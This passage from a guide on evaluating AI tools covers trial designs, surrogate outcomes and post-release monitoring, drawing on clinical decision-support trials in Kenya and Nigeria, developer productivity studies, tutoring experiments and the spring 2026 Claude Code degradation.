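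A crossover trial works only if the first period does not affect the second. Gao and colleagues found no sign that Scout's effect depended on the order, but a test with 20 people could easily miss a moderate difference. The problem would probably be worse in the Kenyan clinics, because officers would keep what they had learned from the tool's warnings after it was switched off. Patients also can't cross over when the outcome is permanent, such as lasting harm from an untreated infection, although officers still can because they treat different patients in each period.

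### Stepped rollouts

An organisation that intends to give everyone a tool can still test it by randomising when each group receives it. In this design, called a stepped rollout or stepped-wedge trial, groups switch from usual care to the tool at different times until all of them have it. Penda could have started with none of the 16 clinics using the tool and added four each month, so that all had it by the fifth month.

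Most visits with the tool take place in the later months, so the analysis has to compare groups within the same period, as with a staged rollout of software. The analysis is more complicated if the tool's effect grows as people learn to use it.

The design suits organisations that can't train everyone at once. It is less suitable when there is real doubt about safety, because it eventually exposes everyone to the system. In that case, the organisation would need a rule for stopping the rollout before the next group switches.

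Duke Health made 8,306 staff accounts eligible to use Scout from 9 July 2026, according to *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026). If it had given departments access in random order over several months, it could have measured Scout's effect on ordinary work at little extra cost.

Delaying access for half of the staff is a simpler alternative. A trial registration republished by Syfrah describes a plan to give 284 physicians at a large academic health system an AI tool that summarises patient records, with half receiving it 90 days before everyone else. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* lists the physicians' own ratings of their workload as the main outcome. This design avoids most of the problems with calendar time, but it cannot measure harms that take longer than the delay to appear.

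### Separating the tool from its training and interface

The Kenyan trial compared usual care with a package that included the model, the prompt, the coloured lights and the warnings that officers had to acknowledge. If the notes improved because a red box made officers pause and reread them, a cheaper program without the model might have worked as well. This is plausible because Korom and colleagues report that an earlier system of fixed reminders at Penda, together with other improvements, raised adherence to treatment guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year.

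The trial could have tested this with a third group of officers who used the same lights and warnings, controlled by fixed rules instead of the model. Comparing this group with usual care would show the effect of the reminders and the interface, and comparing it with the AI group would show what the model adds. Adding the group while keeping the same precision would raise the target from 9,000 patients to 13,500. The trial would probably need even more, because the model's own effect is likely to be smaller than the effect of the whole package.

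A factorial trial can separate the effect of training in a similar way. It randomizes separately whether each officer gets the tool and whether she gets extra training, which creates four groups. If the tool works equally well with and without the training, every patient contributes to the estimates of both effects, and the trial needs hardly any more patients. Testing whether the training makes the tool work better needs about four times as many patients to detect an effect of the same size. The larger trial may be justified here, because in an earlier study in the same clinics the tool's effect grew after Penda began actively encouraging officers to use it.

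### Reporting the trial and applying it to a newer model

CONSORT is a checklist of what authors should report about a randomised trial. In 2020, Xiaoxuan Liu and her colleagues published an extension, CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items for trials of AI systems. Under these items, authors should state which version of the system they tested, its intended use, what a site needs to run it, and how much skill its users need. They should describe how they obtained and selected the inputs, how they handled poor or missing data, what the system produced, and how its output contributed to decisions. They should also report any analysis of the system's errors, or explain why they did none, and state how others can get access to the system or its code.

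Agweyu and colleagues followed two extensions of the CONSORT reporting checklist, CONSORT-AI and the one for cluster-randomised trials. They published their prompt and settings, so other researchers can examine much of the system, and Penda offers a demonstration copy for a set-up fee of $700 and up to $500 a month. A reporting checklist improves the description of a trial but not its design, so a trial can follow every item and still have too few patients to detect a rare harm.

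Good reporting also helps readers decide whether a result applies to a later version. The last patient in Kenya enrolled on 16 July 2025, and the results appeared on 26 June 2026, after OpenAI had released GPT-5 and several successors. Agweyu and colleagues therefore describe their findings as a benchmark for a particular time and expect newer models to reason better and have better safety filters.

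A better model will not necessarily make a better system, because people may respond to it differently. Suppose a newer model gave 30% fewer harmful recommendations than the one in the *Nature Health* study, but wrote so persuasively that officers adopted 90% of them instead of 58%. The number of harmful recommendations that reached the notes would rise from 67 to about 72.

Researchers can use the failure rate in these clinics and the similarity between patients of the same officer to plan another trial, whatever model they test. The way officers respond to coloured warnings may also carry over to other models if the interface and the number of warnings stay much the same. The error rate of GPT-4o's advice does not carry over. The setting matters too, since the trial took place in one private urban network, and Richard Riley, a co-author, cautions that researchers still need to test whether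 the findings apply in richer countries.

Penda does not need to repeat the trial every time it changes the model. It could first run the new version on records from the trial and have physicians compare its advice with the old version's, including in cases that get a green light. Then it could let a few officers use the new version and record how many warnings they see and how often they act on them. If the advice is at least as good and the officers respond the same way, the old result is still a reasonable guide. If the new version issues twice as many warnings, or starts to prescribe without an officer's approval, Penda needs a new trial.

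Duke Health does part of this with Scout. Its clinicians review answers for each new use, add them to a permanent test set, and rerun the set when the model or the prompt changes. A language model grades the new answers against the patient's records, but it raises many false alarms. Gao and colleagues checked 187 of Scout's claims by hand. The grader had flagged 17 as unsupported, but the records supported 11 of those. The grader had correctly approved the other 170, so clinicians may be able to concentrate on the claims it flags, though the check covered only five patients.

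## How the choice of outcome changes what a trial finds

In the Kenyan trial, AI Consult improved the officers' notes but did not significantly reduce treatment failures, so the tool looks successful or unproven depending on which result a reader sees. The ratings of the notes are a substitute outcome, an early measure used in place of the benefit people want, in this case recovery. Researchers like substitutes because they are quick to collect and change readily with a new tool. But a substitute can improve when the benefit does not, and studies in medicine, programming and teaching show several ways this happens.

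### Fewer errors in the notes, similar reports from patients

Before that trial began, Penda gave the same tool to half of its clinicians in 15 Nairobi clinics. It assigned clinicians at random within each clinic, because its clinics serve different kinds of patients. GPT-4o's coloured warnings were shown to 57 clinicians. For the other 49, the software ran in shadow mode, logging the warnings without displaying them. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups over 39,849 visits between 30 January and 18 April 2025. OpenAI paid for the study, and some of the researchers work there.

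A panel of 108 physicians, who knew nothing about the tool or the aims of the study, read the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They scored the history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. Korom and colleagues also gave the same instructions to two later OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3. The table shows how much less often clinicians with the tool made errors.

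| Part of the visit | Physicians (95% confidence interval) | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 32% (22% to 41%) | 47% | 46% |
| Tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 19% | 16% |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 22% | 19% |

The patients' own reports showed no clear difference. When Penda phoned them eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients (p = 0.23).

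These results do not contradict each other. The physicians' ratings imply that about 57% of visits without the tool contained a treatment error, and about 49% of visits with it. Yet about 96% of patients felt better within days, so most of these errors cannot have stopped a patient from recovering. Suppose an error makes a patient 5 percentage points less likely to feel better. Preventing errors in 7.2% of visits would then lower the share of unwell patients by

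0.072 × 0.05 ≈ 0.4 percentage points,

close to the half point that Korom and colleagues observed. Detecting a fall from 4.3% to 3.8% would take about 24,400 patients per group, even without clustering, and fewer than 8,000 per group answered the phone. The patients' reports are therefore compatible with a small benefit and with none.

The records may also have improved more than the care did. The physicians could judge only what clinicians had written, and by the end of the study the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. If a clinician has always asked about fever but now writes down the answer, her history-taking score rises although the patient gets the same care. History-taking improved the most, which is consistent with this explanation. However, the median visit also lasted longer with the tool, 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0, so clinicians may have asked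 more questions as well as typed more. The physicians also found fewer inappropriate prescriptions, which is a difference in treatment and not only in note-taking.

The effect on history and treatment was larger when language models graded the notes than when physicians did. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Clinicians had revised their notes until one OpenAI model no longer flagged problems, and another OpenAI model then graded the notes. The usual check on a grader would not have revealed the problem, because both models agreed with the physicians more often than the physicians agreed with one another. A grader can agree well with people on individual records and still exaggerate the difference between two groups if its errors favour one group's style.

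### The induction period

All these figures come from the weeks after 1 March. Korom and colleagues treated February as an induction period, in which clinicians got used to the tool while engineers adjusted its prompt and fixed delays that made its warnings arrive too late. During induction, treatment errors were only 4.3% less common with the tool (95% confidence interval −3.0% to 11.1%).

Penda then began to push for wider use of the tool. Respected clinicians coached their colleagues, and managers told each clinician how often they left a red warning unresolved and how they ranked among their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%, while the comparable share in the group without the tool stayed near 40%.

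Korom and colleagues credit this campaign with much of the tool's success. They may be right, but the evidence is not strong. Judging from the published intervals, chance alone would produce a difference this large between the two periods' effects on treatment errors about 7% of the time. For tests, the effect was slightly larger during induction. The engineers' repairs could also explain some of the improvement.

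Leaving out an induction period is reasonable if the question is how a tool performs once it works properly and staff know how to use it. But a clinic that wants to know what to expect in the first month needs the February results, and one that wants to match the later figures should also plan for the coaching.

Penda's ranking also rewarded clinicians for making red warnings disappear. They could do this by changing the treatment or by changing how they described the patient, and the count of red warnings does not show which they did.

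Outcomes reported by patients can also be misleading. Korom and colleagues found that 12.3% of patients given an appropriate prescription sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those given an inappropriate one. Some patients probably came for an antibiotic they did not need and were satisfied when they got it. A tool that correctly discouraged such prescriptions would therefore seem to make care worse on this measure.

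### Physicians who had met the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared people who read the notes with physicians who had examined the patient. It studied 660 visits to two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. Each patient first saw one of 21 community health workers, who have a three-year diploma. The health worker wrote a plan, received comments from a language model, and could then write a revised plan. The model was the September 2024 version of OpenAI's o1-mini, according to the trial's registration, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck and colleagues, 2026).

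A physician at the clinic examined and treated the patient independently, and later rated both of the health worker's plans without knowing which was which. Both plans were for the same case, as in a paired offline test. But the study could not measure recovery under either plan, because neither was used to treat the patient.

The health workers changed the prescription in 54% of visits, the diagnosis in 41% and the tests in 33%. In 95% of visits, they reported that the model had helped them provide better care. The other judges disagreed about whether it had helped.

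| Measure | Without assistance | Change with assistance, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan not fully appropriate, according to the treating physician (450 patients) | 64% | −0.9 (−4.0 to 2.2) |
| The same question, for 59 selected patients | 93% | −3.6 (−13.0 to 5.8) |
| The same 59 patients, according to outside reviewers who read the notes | 63% | −15.8 (−24.4 to −7.2) |
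| Wrong treatment for malaria, urinary infection or anaemia, according to laboratory tests | 7.4% | −0.4 (−1.2 to 0.4) |

The treating physicians did notice some small changes. Revised plans less often left out a medication the patient needed (by 2.5 points) or care instructions (by 2.2 points). But the number of tests they considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. The rating of whole plans covers fewer patients than the laboratory results because Abaluck and colleagues discarded ratings collected before they fixed a software error, which had always shown the physicians the unassisted plan first.

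The results for laboratory tests were also mixed. The model's comments led health workers to drop some malaria tests, nearly all of which would have been negative, and to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection. The added tests found only one additional patient with each condition.

### Why the reviewers and the physicians disagreed

The three outside reviewers were academic physicians with four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine, and two of them rated each case. They may have understood long-term risks better than the treating physicians did. But the treating physicians had spoken to the patients, and could have known that a patient would not take a daily pill or had come about something else.

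Abaluck and colleagues read the cases and concluded that high blood pressure accounted for much of the disagreement. The model advised health workers to treat it, and the reviewers expected more benefit to patients from this than the treating physicians did. The researchers' prompt had told the model to give high blood pressure low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease, but in the sample reply they publish, the model put the patient's blood pressure first. If that reply is typical, the reviewers rewarded the model for advice the clinics had asked it not to give, though that advice might still have been good for patients.

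The disagreement is less certain than it looks in the table. The two estimates for the 59 patients differ by 12 points. If the estimates are treated as independent, the standard error of that difference is about 6.5 points, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 6% of the time. The researchers chose these patients because the treating physician had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful, or had rated the two plans very differently, so the result does not show how the reviewers would have judged the other patients.

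The treating physicians also missed most cases of anaemia. Blood tests showed anaemia in 49 patients. The health workers' original plans included a test for 4 of them, the revised plans for 5 and the physicians' plans for 4. Judging plans by their agreement with the physicians would have given a lower score to a plan that found the 45 cases the physicians missed.

The model made 3.8 recommendations per patient, of which 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Incomplete information explains some of the poor advice. When Abaluck and colleagues replaced the health worker's description of the patient with the physician's, the model's advice on tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's. The health workers did little to filter out bad advice. They followed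 about a third of the recommendations, and 58% of the changes they adopted brought the plan closer to the physician's.

Trials that use written cases leave out the work of finding out what is wrong. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, randomly assigned 92 physicians to work through written cases with or without GPT-4. Those who had it scored 6.5 percentage points higher on their management decisions (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. Giving every physician the same well-chosen facts makes the comparison fair and precise, but in a clinic somebody first has to ask the right questions to get those facts. The outcome was also a score on a rubric, so the trial shows that GPT-4 can improve decisions in written cases, but not whether patients would do better.

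### Developers who felt faster

The health workers in Kano and the clinicians in Nairobi, all of whom said in a survey that AI Consult had improved their care, may have been right. Researchers have compared programmers' impressions with the time their work took. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in large software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

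The trial measured the relative change in time,

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1,

so S is negative if AI saves time. The developers expected a value of −24%. After the study, they estimated that it had been −20%. The measured value was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted −39% and −38%.

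The developers' own records of how long individual tasks took contradicted their overall impression. They could choose not to use AI when it was allowed, so allowing it should not have slowed them down if they had judged correctly when it would help. One possible reason for the mistake is that waiting for a model and correcting its code feels easier than writing the code, so people remember the work as shorter.

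Earlier experiments had found gains, but many used different tasks or outcomes. Some gave programmers small artificial tasks and found that AI reduced the time taken by up to 56%. Others counted lines of code or pull requests, which are packages of changes that a developer submits for review, and found increases of 14% to 51%. Becker and colleagues point out that AI can raise these counts by making code wordier or by leading people to split the same work into more pull requests. Their own trial fixed the tasks before deciding who could use AI, and included the time spent on corrections after review.

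The result applies to experts who know their code well, working on projects with high standards and using tools from early 2025. Becker and colleagues say it does not show that AI is useless elsewhere or that later models would fail to help in the same setting.

### Why METR's experiment became hard to repeat

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI changed the time per task by −18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (95% confidence interval −38% to +9%), and by −4% for the 47 new ones (−15% to +9%). METR considers both estimates unreliable and thinks the true time savings are probably larger.

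The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. If AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 25% of her time overall. If she withholds half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will measure a saving of only 17%, and if she withholds all of them, it will measure none.

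METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to do tedious work by hand. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. Random assignment could not correct for any of these problems, because developers chose their tasks before assignment and dropped some afterwards.

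One solution is to give everyone the same task and compare two AI models, so that nobody has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, using either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The outcome was how fast the program ran, which does not depend on anyone's impression of their own productivity. A company needs this kind of comparison when deciding whether to replace one model with another, but it does not measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. METR presents the work as an unpolished note, and a single task cannot show how much the newer model would help with other tasks.

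### What people's own estimates measure

Surveys are cheaper than such experiments, but their results depend heavily on the question. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. The two can differ widely. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make a chart in an hour that would have taken her 20 hours by hand. She worked 20 times as fast, but if the chart was worth only two hours of her time, she would never have made it without AI, and the gain in value is much smaller. METR reports in *Featured Research* that the median answer was a 1.4-fold to 2-fold change in value, and that there are reasons to doubt a change that large.

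Estimating time from records has a similar weakness. METR (2026) describes an analysis of 5,305 sessions in which seven of its staff used Claude Code. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times. The researcher considers these figures a soft upper limit on the true gain. People may hand AI the tasks it does best, including some they would otherwise have skipped.

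The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR, which had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, found that the company's benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the employees' answers as very weak evidence, because the employees had put little effort into answering informal polls and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

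The two figures measure different things, so the second does not refute the first. If programming takes up 40% of a project and becomes 12 times as fast while everything else stays the same, the whole project becomes only

1 / (0.6 + 0.4/12) ≈ 1.6

times as fast. Outsiders cannot examine METR's reasoning in full, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

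A gain for one person can also create work for others. *Vibe coding* means writing software mainly by instructing an AI, and the review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data on 22,000 developers that the software company Faros AI published in May 2026. Individual developers kept their gains, but review times, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains. These are a vendor's observations with no control group, so other changes at those companies may be partly responsible. They are still a good reason to count the time of the people who review and repair the code.

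Even questions about errors can produce misleading answers. In Kano, the health workers reported a mistake by the model in only 0.5% of visits, but 56% of the workers agreed in an exit survey that it sometimes made errors. Abaluck and colleagues suspect that the form discouraged reports, because anyone who reported an error had to explain it. People who use a system can judge well whether it is slow, annoying or easy to ignore, but they cannot observe what would have happened without it.

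### Practice scores and exam scores

Help with a task can improve a student's work while weakening the skill the task was meant to build. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested this in mathematics lessons with almost 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. Some students practised with a plain chat interface to GPT-4. Others used a GPT-4 tutor instructed to give hints prepared with teachers and not to give away the answer. A control group had only its books and notes. All the students then sat an exam without help.

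| Version | Practice score compared with the control group | Later exam score compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Safeguarded tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The exam results suggest that the plain version harmed learning and that the safeguarded version neither helped nor harmed it. A school that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that both versions worked. Students had the tool during practice but not during the exam, so only the exam measured what they could do on their own. Students who asked the plain version for the solution had less reason to work it out themselves.

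The experiment shows that safeguards can matter, but not which of them did. The tutor's instructions told it to withhold answers and also included teachers' guidance on each problem, so it had better information than the plain version. The study tested the 2023 version of GPT-4. A newer model would make fewer mathematical mistakes, which could improve its explanations but also make students more tempted to copy its answers.

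A newer experiment with adults found a similar difference. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar Python library, some with an assistant based on GPT-4o. Those with the assistant did not finish significantly faster. On a quiz taken without it, they scored 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The quiz came right after the task, so it measured how much people had learned, not how much they would retain.

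AI assistance does not always weaken skills. In Nairobi, the share of visits in which the first entry triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those without it. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. Clinicians may also have learned to write entries that the model would not flag. The timing of the help could matter too, since AI Consult comments only after the clinician has written something, whereas a student can ask a chatbot before trying the problem.

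### When a substitute outcome can be trusted

Let ΔS be the tool's effect on the substitute outcome and ΔY its effect on the benefit. A simple model of the relationship is

ΔY = b × ΔS + d,

where b is how much the benefit changes when the substitute really improves by one unit, and d is whatever the tool does to the benefit by other routes. A substitute is a safe guide if researchers know b reasonably well and have grounds for thinking that d is small.

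In the Kenyan example, ΔS was 7.2 percentage points fewer treatment errors, but the assumed b was only 0.05, so the benefit was small. In the Turkish school, the plain chatbot raised practice scores, but students did less of the thinking that practice is for, so d was negative and large enough to outweigh any gain. If a tool improves only the written record of care, the relevant b is zero, even if good notes and good care were strongly correlated in the past.

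That last case makes b hard to estimate from old data. Before AI, a clinician who wrote a thorough note had usually done a thorough examination. Once a model suggests what to write, a thorough note may no longer be a sign of one. Old data can also mislead in the other direction. Clinicians have more opportunities for error with sicker patients, who also recover more slowly, so errors look more harmful than they are.

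### Choosing the outcomes for a trial

Researchers can start by listing the steps from the system's output to the benefit, since the effect can disappear at any of them.

| Link | Clinical adviser | Coding assistant | Mathematics tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | The advice is correct | The code runs | The explanation is correct |
| Behaviour | The clinician changes the treatment | The developer checks and uses the code | The student works through the hint |
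| Substitute outcome | Reviewers rate the notes highly | The developer submits more changes | The student solves more practice problems |
| Benefit | The patient recovers | Users get working software sooner, including time for review and repair | The student solves new problems alone, weeks later |

The trial should measure at least one outcome near the end of the chain. Late outcomes usually require more people, partly because there is often little room for improvement. If 4% of patients normally fail to recover and the tool prevents a tenth of those failures, a trial needs about 35,900 independent patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If 20% fail to recover, detecting the same proportional reduction takes about 6,000 per group. Enrolling higher-risk patients can therefore make it practical to measure a late outcome, but the result may not apply to people with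 milder illnesses, and the trial needs closer safety monitoring.

A trial should include at least one measure that a tool cannot affect just by changing the record. The blood tests in Kano are one example, because the wording of a note cannot alter a patient's haemoglobin. Other examples are the running time of METR's program and an exam that students sit without help. For the online shop, suitable measures include whether a payment reaches the customer's bank account and whether she says, in a phone call two weeks later, that she is still using the kettle. A grader's score for the reply is not suitable, and neither is a count of cases that the assistant itself marks as solved.

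Such a measure also has to be relevant. In Kano, laboratory tests covered only three conditions and could not show whether better treatment of blood pressure would prevent a stroke in ten years. A trial that relied on those tests alone would miss any such benefit, so it helps to combine them with ratings from people who know the patient and from specialists who know the long-term risks. If the two groups disagree, researchers can show each what the other knew and ask them to rate the case again, which would help to separate differences in information from differences in opinion.

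If people are supposed to keep or build a skill, the trial also needs to test them without the tool, after enough time for the skill to fade. After six months, Penda could use its shadow mode to hide the warnings from a random half of the clinicians for a week, and compare their first entries with those of clinicians who had never had the tool. If hiding the warnings would put patients at risk, written cases are safer, despite their limits. The shop doesn't need such a test for its customers, who have no need to become skilled at handling refunds, but it may need one for the staff who take over when the assistant fails.

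Researchers should decide in advance what they will conclude if the measures disagree. Penda, for example, might claim that a new version of AI Consult improves care only if treatment failures fall. If the notes improve but the effect on failures is uncertain, it might take that as a reason to run a larger trial. It could use clinicians' opinions to decide how the warnings look and when they appear.

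## Watching the system after release and tracing what a change did

A system keeps changing after its trial ends, and a company can't run a new trial for every change. After release, the company has records of everyone who uses the system, far more people than any trial enrols. But it's hard to tell whether a shift in those records came from the new version or from something else.

### Before and after a change

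Suppose the shop gives its assistant a new prompt on 1 March, and the share of customers who get what they are owed rises from 62% in February to 66% in March. With 10,000 customers in each month, chance alone would almost never produce a four-point rise. But something other than the prompt may have raised the rate. The last awkward Christmas returns may be over, another team may have rewritten a help page, or the provider may have altered the model. Customers whom the old assistant annoyed may also have stopped writing in.

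A before-and-after comparison is enough when the effect is large, sudden and almost never happens otherwise. If replies to English questions start to contain Thai letters just after an update and stop when the engineers undo it, they don't need a comparison group to identify the update as the cause. Undoing a change also helps when the effect is less obvious, because an unrelated event would have to start and stop at the same times as the change to be mistaken for its effect.

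A long record from before the change shows how much the rate varies without it. If the weekly rate averaged 62% over the previous 26 weeks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, four weeks averaging 66% would be about five standard errors above normal, assuming the weeks are independent. But if the rate had already been rising by a quarter of a point a week, those four weeks would have averaged 3.75 points above the earlier 26 even without the new prompt. Safety metrics also need a long record, since OpenAI found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more within one deployment than between successive models. Even a long record can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of another change in the same week.

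A comparison group can help separate the effect of a change from influences that affect everyone. If the shop introduced the new prompt on its website but not in its phone app, the app's users could serve as the comparison group.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website, new prompt from March | 62% | 66% | +4 points |
| App, old prompt throughout | 61% | 64% | +3 points |

The app's customers did better in March without the new prompt, so the shop subtracts their gain:

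(66 − 62) − (64 − 61) = 1 percentage point.

Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the new prompt, though they can start at different levels.

The subtraction adds noise. With 10,000 customers in each of the four cells, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.9 to 2.9 points. Detecting a true one-point effect 80% of the time would take about 73,000 customers per cell. The interval also doesn't account for events that affect only one group, such as a broken payment page in the app. The shop can test the assumption that the groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount by running the same calculation on pairs of earlier months, when both had the old prompt. If those results are often a point or more away from zero, a one-point result in March is weak evidence that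 the new prompt had an effect.

Random assignment gives a better comparison group. The shop can release the new prompt to 95% of customers and keep a random 5% on the old one. In four weeks, at 10,000 conversations a day, it would collect about 14,000 conversations with the old prompt and 266,000 with the new. If the conversations are independent, that is enough to measure the difference in success rates to within about 0.8 percentage points. The season and the help pages then affect both groups alike. A change to a model that both versions use also affects both groups, so comparing them cannot reveal it. The shop also has to maintain the old version, and it shouldn't keep anyone on it if the new one fixes something dangerous.

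### A staggered rollout in customer support

Employers often introduce a tool in stages for practical reasons, without randomising the order. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied such a rollout among 5,172 human customer support agents at a Fortune 500 software company. The tool, built on a version of GPT, monitored each chat and suggested replies and technical documents. Agents could ignore these suggestions. Most of the rollout took place in autumn 2020 and the following winter. Agents had to attend a three-hour training session before using the tool, and places were scarce, so members of the same team started at different times.

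Agents with the tool resolved 2.5 problems an hour, while agents who never got it resolved 1.7. Part of this difference existed before the tool was introduced, since agents who later received it were already resolving 2.0 an hour. Agents also improve with practice. Those who never had the tool went from about 1.8 an hour as beginners to about 2.5 after eight to ten months.

To allow for both, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a difference-in-differences regression,

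y_it = δ_t + α_i + β·AI_it + γX_it + ε_it,

where y_it is the number of problems agent i resolves per hour in month t. The term δ_t captures whatever affects everyone in that month, α_i the agent's usual level, X_it the agent's experience, and ε_it the unexplained remainder. AI_it is 1 if the agent has the tool and 0 otherwise, so β is the estimated effect. With controls only for month and location, the tool appeared to add 0.47 resolutions an hour, or 23.9%. With controls for the individual agent and for experience as well, it added 0.30, or 15.2%. More than a third of the larger estimate had come from who the agents were and how long they had worked there.

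The smaller figure would still be too high if managers, who decided when each agent trained, chose people who were about to improve anyway. To check for this, the researchers used the date an agent's team first got access, which should depend less on that agent's performance. This gave an estimate of 0.55 instead of 0.30. The check shows no sign that the managers' choices inflated the main estimate, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

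Staggered starts can also distort the regression's estimate, because the regression partly compares new users with people who already have the tool. If the tool gives new users 0.3 extra resolutions an hour while earlier users are still gaining another 0.1, that comparison shows an effect of only 0.2. Newer methods avoid such comparisons, and most of them gave larger effects here.

The company had run a randomised pilot with about 50 workers in August 2020, which could have settled some of these doubts. But the researchers could not identify its control group, so they compared the 22 treated agents with all their untreated colleagues. The gains were similar in size to those in the main sample.

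*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI assistant for customer service agents at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba. Agents with access to the assistant finished chats faster and got better ratings, but their customers were as likely as before to return with the same problem within three days. The weakest agents gained most. The top fifth got lower ratings and more repeat contacts, possibly because the tool disrupted how they handled several chats at once. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had also found small losses in quality among the most skilled agents. Managers at Alibaba did not choose who got the tool, so their choices are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

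### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

When a system changes in several ways at once, the effect of each change is much harder to trace. In early March 2026 Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude Code, its coding agent, had got worse. It eventually found three causes, all in the software around the model.

| Change | Live in 2026 | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort (medium instead of high) | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
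| A fault that kept clearing the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| A prompt instruction limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

From 26 March to 7 April, some users had both the lower effort and the clearing fault, while others had neither because they had chosen a higher effort and never left a session idle. For several days in mid-April, none of the three problems was active. Anthropic writes that the combination looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its employees' use reproduced the problems.

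Anthropic had deliberately lowered the reasoning effort because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had found medium effort slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. The tests were right about the direction of both effects, but the company misjudged whether its users cared more about intelligence or speed. It added notices explaining how to raise the effort, but most people stayed on the default. Anthropic restored the higher setting after users said they would rather start with more intelligence and lower the effort for simple tasks.

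The clearing fault began as an attempt to save time and tokens. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the user came back. Instead it deleted reasoning on every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd uses of tools. The deletions also made the system reprocess text that it would otherwise have kept in a cache, which probably explains separate complaints about reaching usage limits too soon.

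This change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by employees. Two unrelated experiments then made the fault harder to find. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, even in the public build. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic later had its own models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the fault when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

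Anthropic calls idle sessions a corner case, but for some people they are normal. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had 11 open when he wrote about the fault, and estimated that he did more prompting in old sessions than in new ones. An average over all sessions can hide such a problem. If idle sessions make up 5% of the total and the fault lowers their success rate by 20 points, the overall rate falls by only one point. Splitting the results by idle time would reveal the larger drop, but someone has to think of making that split.

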